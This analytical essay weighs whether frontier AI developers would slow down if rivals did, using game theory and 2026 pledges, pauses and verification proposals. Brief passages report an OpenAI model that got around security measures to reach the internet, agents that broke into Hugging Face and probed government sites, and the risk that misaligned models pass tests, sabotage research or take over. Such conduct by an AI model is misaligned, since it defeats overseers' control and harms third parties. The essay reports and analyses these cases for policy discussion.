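The researcher acknowledges that repeating this process favours models that can get past the tests. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the tests catch 90% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If 50 out of 100 training attempts produce a misaligned model, 50 aligned and 5 misaligned models pass, so about 9% of the models that pass are misaligned. If alignment is harder and 90 attempts produce a misaligned model, 10 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass, so the share is 47%. In this example, competition leaves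 developers no time for a better method, and how dangerous that is depends on how hard alignment is.

In the post, the researcher hopes to use early AGI systems for later safety work, as in the plans for automated alignment research, but says that until then developers lack time. This is useful evidence because the researcher could have argued instead that alignment research was mainly held up by the lack of stronger models. The researcher also argues that developers should investigate ambiguous warning signs more deeply if they have reasonable assurance that rivals aren't already taking much greater risks. This is one researcher's view, though according to the post, the approach had already motivated major parts of Anthropic's safety research.

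### The race to the top

Anthropic has another argument for staying at the front, which would apply even if alignment research did not need stronger models. Amodei calls it the "race to the top". It goes roughly like this:

1. Several companies can build powerful AI, and others will go ahead whatever Anthropic does.
2. The danger depends heavily on how carefully they build it.
3. If a successful company adopts a careful practice, its rivals will copy it to compete for staff, customers and public approval.
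4. They are more likely to copy a company that is ahead.
5. A careful developer can therefore reduce the total danger most from a position at or near the front.

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that when people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Public examples of copying include the safety frameworks that other leading developers published after Anthropic's first scaling policy, and OpenAI's agreement to admit outside evaluators after Anthropic had committed to it.

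Amodei says the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he admits a "real tension", because "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly but that its record supports the strategy. He also says a company can influence others without leading, though less powerfully. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic said more bluntly after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place".

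In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races, one to the top and one to superintelligence, and draws other companies into both. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them is worth the acceleration. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, Anthropic could still influence others if it were second or tied for first.

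Mowshowitz's last point means that Anthropic could follow closely behind the leader instead of leading or leaving the field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's influence lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points if it leads and by 4 if it follows closely. Leading is then better only if it adds less than 1 point more risk through acceleration than following closely does. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei's examples show that influence exists, but not how much of it depends on being first.

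The argument also works less well for safety measures that make a product less useful to customers. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are so strict that they block some legitimate research. According to Amodei's reply to Calvin, competitors haven't always matched these filters, and sometimes use this as a selling point by advertising their own models as more permissive. The February revision of the scaling policy also complicates the argument. The policy was one of the practices Anthropic hoped others would follow, but its strictest commitments now depend on what others do.

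### Rivalry between countries

The American government has opposed slowing down because of China. In September 2026, after Amodei and other company heads had called for slower development, President Trump said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He added, "Whoever wins AI, wins", as TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* reports. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the country couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

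China did not welcome the proposal either. According to TechRadar, Beijing dismissed it as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that fearmongering and "malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei made this response more likely by warning in his essay that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and by combining cooperation on safety with continued restrictions on exports to China. Beijing could easily see that as a request to accept second place.

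Neither reaction shows whether China would join a slowdown, because Bessent was making a prediction and Beijing was criticising American motives. But both affect what companies can expect. An American developer that wants to slow down faces a government that wants it to stay ahead, and it can't assume that Chinese developers will wait.

For some developers, national rivalry is a motive separate from market share. Anthropic refuses to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies, even when they operate through other countries, and Amodei says this costs it significant short-term business. A company that mentioned China only to justify its own growth would have less reason to turn that business away. Amodei also believes the rivalry leaves room for some restraint. The Los Angeles Times quotes him arguing that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively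 little strategic advantage.

### Reasons to build without rivals

Some motives for building AI are older than the current race. Amodei trained as a biologist and wanted to find better treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected him and his family. He moved into AI in 2014, seven years before Anthropic existed, because he thought it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up that work. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that as a schoolboy he hardly noticed the dot-com boom around him because he was interested in "discovering fundamental scientific truth". A person with these motives would presumably want to keep building AI even without rivals.

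People also build AI because they expect it to make them or their societies richer. This motive doesn't depend on competition. A company with no rivals would still develop a better model if customers were willing to pay more for it, though it could take an extra year without losing them to a competitor.

A wish for profit or independence can also make a company resist rules that would apply equally to its competitors. In Axios, the New York legislator Alex Bores criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Other American developers would have to undergo these audits too, so the requirement wouldn't necessarily put OpenAI behind them. Fear of losing to those developers therefore doesn't fully explain OpenAI's resistance, though the company might have had other objections, such as having to follow different rules in different states.

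Some people in the field think the danger is small. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has compared the intelligence of today's language models to that of a cat and often disputes that AI threatens humanity's existence, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns ‘self-improving AI’ could arrive sooner than expected*. If he is right, developers have much less reason to slow down, whether or not they have rivals.

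This can't be the whole explanation at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that the company has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to". Amodei, who is more hopeful, believes the right choices can make the risks very small and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer thought AI could be built safely. But Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of an essay Amodei wrote in January 2026, says Amodei appears committed to racing because he thinks others will go ahead regardless.

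Expected benefits can also affect the pace directly, because someone who hopes AI will cure diseases has a reason to want it soon. But competition better explains why OpenAI would rearrange its work after a Google release, or why Anthropic would make a safety commitment depend on its competitors. Without competition, developers would probably still build more capable AI, but more slowly, as the companies in Gan's model do when they coordinate.

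## Whether developers would slow down if others did

A developer that races because its rivals do might slow down if it were assured that they were slowing down too. Whether it would depends on how much it would gain by racing while everyone else held back.

### Two games that differ by one number

Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. Each scores every outcome by how good it would be, counting profit, safety and anything else it cares about. The table shows invented scores for one developer.

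| The developer | Its rival | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Slows down | 4 | 4 |
| Slows down | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Races | Slows down | 3 | 5 |

In the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who trusts the others to stay prefers to wait for the stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does.

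Let *p* be the probability that the rival slows down. Slowing down has an expected payoff of 4*p* in either game. In the stag hunt, racing has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so slowing down is better only if *p* is above 2/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing has an expected payoff of 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, so slowing down would be better only if *p* were above 2, which is impossible.

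A developer would therefore slow down if its rival did in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. In the dilemma, even a developer certain that its rival has slowed down gets more from racing (5) than from slowing down (4).

Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because developers would make the same complaints in both. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, since AI may be safer if everyone slows down but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. The same is true in a stag hunt. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma can also sincerely want a binding agreement, because it prefers slowing together (4) to racing together (2), but it would break the agreement if it could get away with it. The two kinds of developer behave differently only once their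 rivals have stopped, and nobody has observed that yet.

In general, the threshold is *L* / (*L* + *G*), where *L* is what a developer loses by slowing down while its rival races (2 − 0 = 2 in the stag hunt) and *G* is what it gains by slowing down when its rival does too (4 − 3 = 1). In the prisoner's dilemma, *G* is negative, so there is no threshold.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield listed five conditions that favour cooperation between developers in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), and each affects a term in this formula. High trust means a high *p*. Low exposure (a developer loses little if the others cheat) and shared downside (everyone suffers if nobody cooperates) make *L* smaller. Shared upside and low advantage (cheating gains little) make *G* larger. In the stag hunt above, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in favour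 of cooperation lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2.

Having more rivals makes assurance harder to get. Suppose a developer has four rivals, and a joint slowdown fails if any of them races. If each rival is 90% likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is about 66%, just below the threshold.

### How the fear of catastrophe changes the game

A developer that thinks racing is dangerous will expect to gain less by continuing to race after others slow down. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* questions treating AI as an ordinary arms race, because winning is worth little if the winner's AI destroys the winner too.

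Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, racing by one or both developers ends in catastrophe with probability *q*, while slowing down together is safe. Both developers value a catastrophe at 0, so racing alone is worth 5(1 − *q*) and racing together is worth 2(1 − *q*).

| Chance of catastrophe | Racing alone | Racing together | Slowing down pays if the rival slows with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
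| 0% | 5.0 | 2.0 | Never |
| 10% | 4.5 | 1.8 | Never |
| 30% | 3.5 | 1.4 | Above 74% |
| 40% | 3.0 | 1.2 | Above 55% |
| 60% | 2.0 | 0.8 | Above 29% |

The dilemma becomes a stag hunt when *q* exceeds 20%, because racing alone is then worth less than 4. Above that point, the more dangerous a developer thinks racing is, the less assurance it needs that others will slow down too.

The table assumes that a catastrophe is no worse for a developer than being left behind, but most people would disagree. If a developer scores a catastrophe as −10, racing alone is worth 5 − 15*q*, and the game changes at a risk of about 7%.

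But a developer that is sure its rival will race still does better by racing too, as long as its own restraint doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. Slowing down becomes the better choice only if a second racer adds a lot to the danger. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% with one racer and 50% with two, and a catastrophe again scores −10. If the rival races, slowing down is worth −2 and racing −4. If the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4 and racing 2. The developer does better by slowing down in both cases, so it doesn't need assurance that its rival will slow down too.

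Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman apply similar reasoning to countries in *The Manhattan Trap*. A government has a reason to race to build superintelligence if it expects the technology to give it a decisive military advantage. But rivals that expect the same have a reason to attack before that government succeeds, and a system powerful enough to provide such an advantage may also escape its makers' control. Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, and that cooperation is therefore possible.

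Their conclusion depends on governments believing in the danger as well as the advantage. A government that expects to win and doubts that it could lose control is still in a prisoner's dilemma. The same goes for companies. If one developer puts the risk at 5% and several others put it at 40%, the less worried one will race even if it knows the others have stopped. Once the others realise this, they have no reason to expect it to hold back, so they race as well.

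### What developers have said they would do

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a value-aligned and safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise depends on a rival being ahead rather than on rivals slowing down, and OpenAI decides whether the rival is careful enough to qualify.

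Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, came closer to saying he would slow down if others did at Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he answered, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). In a joint session with Amodei, which the World Economic Forum transcribed, Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good so that society could get this right, but that it would require some coordination.

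Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years. Amodei thought it could come in one to two, but said he preferred the longer timeline. When the moderator suggested he could just slow down, Amodei replied that he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and it would be very hard to enforce an agreement with them. He argued that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

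So Amodei treated the competition with Google DeepMind as a stag hunt that two people could settle by talking. He doubted that anyone could get the necessary assurance with China, so his own restraint depended on an export policy that, as the moderator pointed out, the American government wasn't following.

In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for the option of a globally coordinated pause, Axios reports, and OpenAI followed within days. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that Altman and Pachocki wrote a post proposing an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed. In that post, they also listed building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals.

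In *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, the signatories wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked for an international effort to develop tools for pacing it, but they didn't promise to slow down, even if others did. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" but want to have the option later.

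The signatories also disagreed about slowing development. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" to survive. His colleague Joshua Achiam didn't know what form the tools for pacing should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. All of them commented in a personal capacity. The signatures of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta likewise reflect their own views and don't commit either company.

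Amodei published his first essay on pacing on September 12, and Altman answered two days later. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) interprets his answer as a direct reply to Amodei, who had said that companies could not coordinate without an exemption from antitrust law. Altman thought they could begin coordinating without one.

Altman's position was also less conditional than the earlier statements. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote, as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He said OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work will be safe, before any large reinforcement learning run it expects to make a model much more capable. He accepted that such measures slow progress but didn't say how much slower OpenAI would go. He wanted government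 help mainly with coordination between countries.

Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported pacing as long as it wasn't controlled by a handful of organisations. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and cited Meta's own delay of a model. A company can delay a product it considers unsafe without wanting the whole field's pace to be limited. If Zuckerberg thinks the danger is modest, Meta could be the sceptical developer that keeps the others racing.

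### Why conditional promises are weak evidence

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. A promise to slow down if everyone else does is cheap talk while anyone is still racing, because the speaker doesn't have to act on it. A critic in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* described Anthropic's position in June as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

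In both games, even a developer that plans to race has a reason to make the promise, because it gains if the promise persuades its rival to slow down. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gets 5 instead of 2. In the stag hunt, where a developer might race because it doesn't trust its rival, it gets 3 instead of 2.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is in a stag hunt. It also thinks that 90% of developers in a stag hunt would publicly support a conditional slowdown, as would 60% of those in a prisoner's dilemma. Hearing the developer support one should raise the rival's estimate only to 60%. If the rival needs to be two-thirds sure that the developer is in a stag hunt before it slows down, it would still race.

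The promises still have some value. If every other company agreed to pause, Hassabis's answer at Davos would make it harder for him to refuse. His employees could hold him to it, and many could easily find another job. Some disclosures also require a company to give up an advantage. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that they had published the company's perplexity figures despite their competitive sensitivity, to help establish a shared measure of progress. Rivals learn something from those figures even if they don't publish their own.

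Talk can also help if developers are in a stag hunt and don't know it. Each might be willing to slow down but expect the others to refuse. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed the July statement because he hoped it would create common knowledge that coordination might be needed. He also wanted the companies to start designing the coordination mechanisms themselves. Common knowledge could raise *p* in a stag hunt but would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma.

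### Slowing down without assurance

A developer that slows down while its rivals continue gives better evidence of its willingness than one that only promises to, because it risks losing something. Anthropic has done this several times with finished models. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed releasing the first Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure the technology was safe. In February 2025, while Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, staff warned him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. He postponed the release for almost a week of tests and called the decision "painful", according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). The tests showed that the model was less dangerous than feared.

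The slowdowns of late 2026 are more informative than delayed releases, because they affected training and research.

| Developer and date | What slowed down | Length | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for deployment | Two weeks | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | No fixed end | A model evaded safeguards and reached the internet |
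| Anthropic, announced in November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident |
| Anthropic, announced in November | Use of a new frontier model to improve its successors | 14 days per model | No incident |

Kahn (2026) links OpenAI's two-week pause in August to the break-in at Hugging Face. The pause did not cover all training, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Lotz reports that in September an internal model got around security measures to gain unauthorised internet access. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI would resume training its latest models only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

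Altman and Brockman acknowledged that these pauses hurt OpenAI competitively. Brockman also said that OpenAI had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint so that engineers could work on securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

However, a company whose agents have just broken into another company has good reasons to stop that have nothing to do with its rivals. It may face lawsuits, lose customers, or suffer the next break-in itself. OpenAI's pauses show that competition doesn't force a developer to keep going whatever the consequences, but they are little evidence of whether OpenAI would slow down for a danger that had not yet caused an embarrassing incident.

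Anthropic's delay is a better test because, by Amodei's account, no incident or credible concern about one prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and was moving more than 100 others. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that staff also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in internal systems. Both efforts used staff who could have been making models more capable.

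Anthropic left itself exceptions. Small-scale research and development continued during the delay. The 14-day rule stops researchers from using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, but they can use it for safety and security research once Anthropic has confirmed it is safe for internal use. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which work counts as safety. A better way to train agents, for example, might improve both safety and capabilities.

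Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic's customers hardly noticed the delay. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. Tech Trenches does believe that Anthropic delayed something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus on 26 October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic is also less likely to have invented the delay for publicity, since it listed the decision among the risks to investors five weeks before Amodei presented it as a safety measure.

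Even so, Anthropic had selfish reasons to delay. If someone stole its weights, it could lose its lead immediately, so it would want to protect them even if it cared only about winning. Delaying could also earn it a reputation for caution. Fortune (2026) observed in September that two of the leading companies seemed to be competing to look the most concerned about safety, without slowing down so much that customers would leave for a more capable model. A company that slows down within that limit may gain at least as much as it loses.

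Investors showed no sign of expecting the delay to cost Anthropic much. The company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise doesn't measure what investors thought of the delay.

### Six weeks compared with a lead

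Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is almost half of that lead, and about 12% to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead.

This loss assumes that everything stopped for six weeks, but some research continued. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 2% to 3% of a three-month lead. The actual loss depends on how much the continued research can make up for the late start.

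Anthropic is also slowing down from a higher speed. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double the speed, a developer that stopped for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did the year before. Slowing down in this sense means going slower than would otherwise be possible, which is also how Altman described pacing.

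The length of a delay matters because a developer's loss doesn't rise evenly with it. Suppose a developer is 13 weeks ahead of a rival that doesn't slow down. If it stops completely for six weeks, it is still seven weeks ahead. A second six-week stop leaves it one week ahead, and a third leaves it five weeks behind. In the terms used earlier, *L* stays small while the developer keeps its lead and rises sharply when it falls behind. A developer may therefore choose the first stop without any assurance that its rivals will stop too, but refuse the third unless they do.

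Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait on its own. The difference of 46 to 76 days could be a rough measure of how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to wait too. If the wait held up everything else, 14 days would use up about 15% of a three-month lead, while 60 to 90 days would use up between two-thirds and all of it. Reuters, in the Global News report, connected the shorter period with pressure from investors to keep up in the race.

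That reading assumes Amodei means what he says about the 60 to 90 days, which he has not had to observe. He also describes the 14 days as an experiment that Anthropic may extend, so part of the difference could be caution about an untried rule. Still, the difference fits the conditional-slowdown claim better than it fits a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that planned to exploit its rivals' restraint would be unlikely to ask for a rule that also bound itself, unless it expected to evade the rule or thought the wait would hurt its rivals more.

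The delays also show that Anthropic will sometimes do more than its own policy requires. In February it had made its strictest safety commitments conditional on what other developers did, yet it postponed this training run without any sign that they would follow. So a developer will sometimes slow down without assurance that others will, at least when the delay is short and it has other reasons for it. It is still unknown whether a developer would accept a delay long enough to lose its lead.

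Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. If it did so while a rival overtook it, that would be strong evidence that it can slow down without assurance that others will, even when it has a lot to lose. The rivals' reactions would also matter, because a developer in a stag hunt should be more willing to slow down after seeing another do it. So far, neither company has presented its slowdown as a response to the other's. OpenAI acted after its models misbehaved, and Amodei said Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

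## What it would take to make a slowdown credible

A developer whose decision to slow down depends on its rivals needs better evidence than their promises. In June 2026, Anthropic called for the option of a global pause, loosely modeled on the arms-control agreements for intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American, Anthropic thinks the leading laboratories would all have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down.

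Assurance of this kind has four requirements:

1. A measurable limit, so that everyone agrees on what counts as slowing down.
2. A way to check it that doesn't rely on the developer's word.
3. A consequence for breaking it that costs the developer more than it gains.
4. Coverage of every developer able to take the lead, since one outsider can keep the others racing.

Inspections and penalties can partly replace each other. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer scored 4 if both sides slowed down and 5 if it raced alone, so breaking the agreement gained it 1. Suppose inspectors detect a violation with probability *d*, and the violator then loses *F*. The developer does better by keeping the agreement whenever *d* × *F* is more than 1. The penalty therefore has to be more than about 1.1 if inspectors catch nine violations in ten, and more than 10 if they catch one in ten.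 But no penalty works if nobody can say what counts as a violation, or if the developer most likely to race never joined.

### Amodei's evaluators and waiting period

Amodei's September plan has three steps. In the first, each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the same ongoing access as its employees. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators station inside banks.

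In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on how fast AI may advance unchecked. In the third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, mentions a speed limit on recursive self-improvement as one possible subject for those talks.

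This plan defined who would check a limit more clearly than what the limit would be. Amodei's November essay went further, with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable new model may help build its successors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend the wait, and Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a shorter version of the same rule.

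How much a wait slows a company depends on how often it finishes a new model. If it finishes one every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would leave its researchers using the previous model for a third to a half of each cycle. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a wait of perhaps nine months, which would mean the same company's researchers were always using a model one or two generations behind its newest. A longer wait also delays when a misaligned model could sabotage AI research or align its successor to itself.

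If a law measured a delay in days, it would have to define when the count begins. This is difficult because a developer can keep training an existing model in small steps, so the law would have to specify when the result is a new model. Inspectors would also have to see what people use the model for, since a company could present capability research as safety work. An evaluator embedded in the company could find this out, but an outsider who only tests released models could not.

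### OpenAI's thresholds

In OpenAI's November essay, Altman and Brockman propose limits on capability instead of time. They want evolving limits on how far even perfectly aligned AI may surpass people, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the model.

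To measure capability, they favour perplexity, Pachocki's measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Developers can measure perplexity before training a model for any particular use, and it has kept tracking progress while ordinary benchmarks became too easy.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief said different companies' scores aren't directly comparable. One reason is that log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, both giving it the same probability *p*, where −log *p* is 200. If the first splits the passage into 250 tokens and the second splits it into 200 longer ones, the first scores 200 / 250 = 0.80 and the second scores 200 / 200 = 1.00. The second model looks worse by more than twice the gap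 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Dividing by the number of characters would correct this, since both models would then score 0.20. The choice of text is harder to correct for. OpenAI tests its models on its own code, and a rival's model might predict that code badly because it was trained on a different mix of data. The companies could agree on a common text, but a developer could then train on it to get a better score. An independent body could keep the text secret, but it would then need access to every company's models.

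Pachocki also writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains from reasoning in written steps, which has greatly increased what models can do. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them. If the industry had agreed in 2023 to stop at a score slightly better than GPT-4's, developers could have built most of the reasoning models that followed without breaking the agreement.

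Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, either. Some text is unpredictable, so the score can't fall to zero. Suppose the floor is 0.60. An improvement from 0.99 to 0.94 then removes about 13% of the avoidable error, while an improvement from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of it. Both steps are 0.05, but the second is probably a much larger gain in intelligence. A limit that allowed equal steps in the score would therefore become looser as models improved.

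Pachocki thinks developers can find ways to compare their models once they agree to be open about them. So far only OpenAI has published its scores, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The proposal doesn't set a first limit or a date. International Business Times, citing Reuters, reports that the proposal also doesn't specify the safety milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it.

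### Limiting how companies use their computers

The AI Futures Project would limit the inputs to AI research instead of its outputs. In August it suggested that companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. That leaves at most 5% for private capability research. Auditors wouldn't have to judge whether a project was really about safety, because a company would have little reason to develop a valuable new method where its rivals could read about it.

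*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published for the AI Futures Project on 18 November, sets out a more detailed proposal. Companies would first regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. The companies would then move computing power from capability research to serving customers and safety work.

A company would prepare a disclosure as follows:

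1. It logs everything that runs on its chips, including who ran it, on what kind of chip, for how long, with which model and data, and whether the results will feed into training.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on one standard chip, because an hour on a new chip can be worth many on an old one.
3. AI systems and people sort the work into capability research and everything else, and estimate how much capacity was idle.
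4. It publishes the shares.

Larsen and Dean illustrate this with a made-up company, before and after it moves its computing power:

| Use of computing power (illustrative) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that adds little to capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

These figures don't come from any real company, and the second column doesn't show the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean use for their main estimate. They roughly estimate that if companies kept to that cap from January 2027, the intelligence explosion (a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI research on AI) would come a year later.

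A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows why the delay might be about that long. Cutting capability research from 64% to 15% of a company's computing power leaves slightly less than a quarter of the computing power it had for that research. If the company's total computing power grows fourfold each year, the amount for capability research will be back to its former level in a little over a year. After that, the company stays about a year behind where it would have been, unless someone lowers the cap. A company that now uses less than 64% of its computing power for capability research would lose less time.

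The estimate also assumes that companies start on time and comply, and that they can't do much capability research under another name. Larsen and Dean therefore count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. But much alignment research makes models more useful, as training with human feedback did, so it would have to compete with ordinary capability research for the same 15%.

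Larsen and Dean write that they aren't very confident in any single detail. They think a one-year delay is "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover", and that governments should use the year to set up something more durable. This could be the AI Futures Project's own plan for an international agreement or a similar plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI.

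The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, also favours moving resources instead of stopping research, but only if automated AI research passes a threshold at which it is likely to pose severe risks. Waiting for that threshold would avoid a slowdown that turned out to be unnecessary. However, it brings back the problem of measuring capability, because someone has to notice in time that a company has crossed the threshold.

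### Checking the figures

Computing power is easier to check than most things about AI. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that inspectors can measure it, for example in operations per second or connected devices, and that only a few companies have enough of it to matter. A company could leave a data centre out of its logs, but an auditor could compare the logs with its chip purchases and electricity bills.

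Larsen and Dean argue that almost any other limit needs the same kind of audit. A company might observe a waiting period on most of its chips and ignore it on the rest, which it could not do if auditors accounted for all the chips.

Better methods are much harder to see. Cravath's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) notes that what a model can do depends on more than the number of calculations used in training. Better data and designs let a developer get the same result with fewer calculations, as does *distillation*, in which a model learns from the answers of another, usually stronger one. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a company cut to a quarter of its computing power can do as much after about 15 months as it did before the cut. Its researchers might also find the next big improvement in experiments small enough to fit under the cap.

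The AI Futures Project proposes measuring capabilities as well, and tightening the limits if capabilities rise too fast. This seems better than relying on any single measure. An audit of computing power misses better methods, but perplexity would show those that improve pretraining, and tests of finished models would show progress in reasoning. A developer could still cheat on all three measures, but it would have to hide the computing power it used, obtain a misleading perplexity score and make its model do badly on tests, which would give employees and embedded evaluators many chances to notice.

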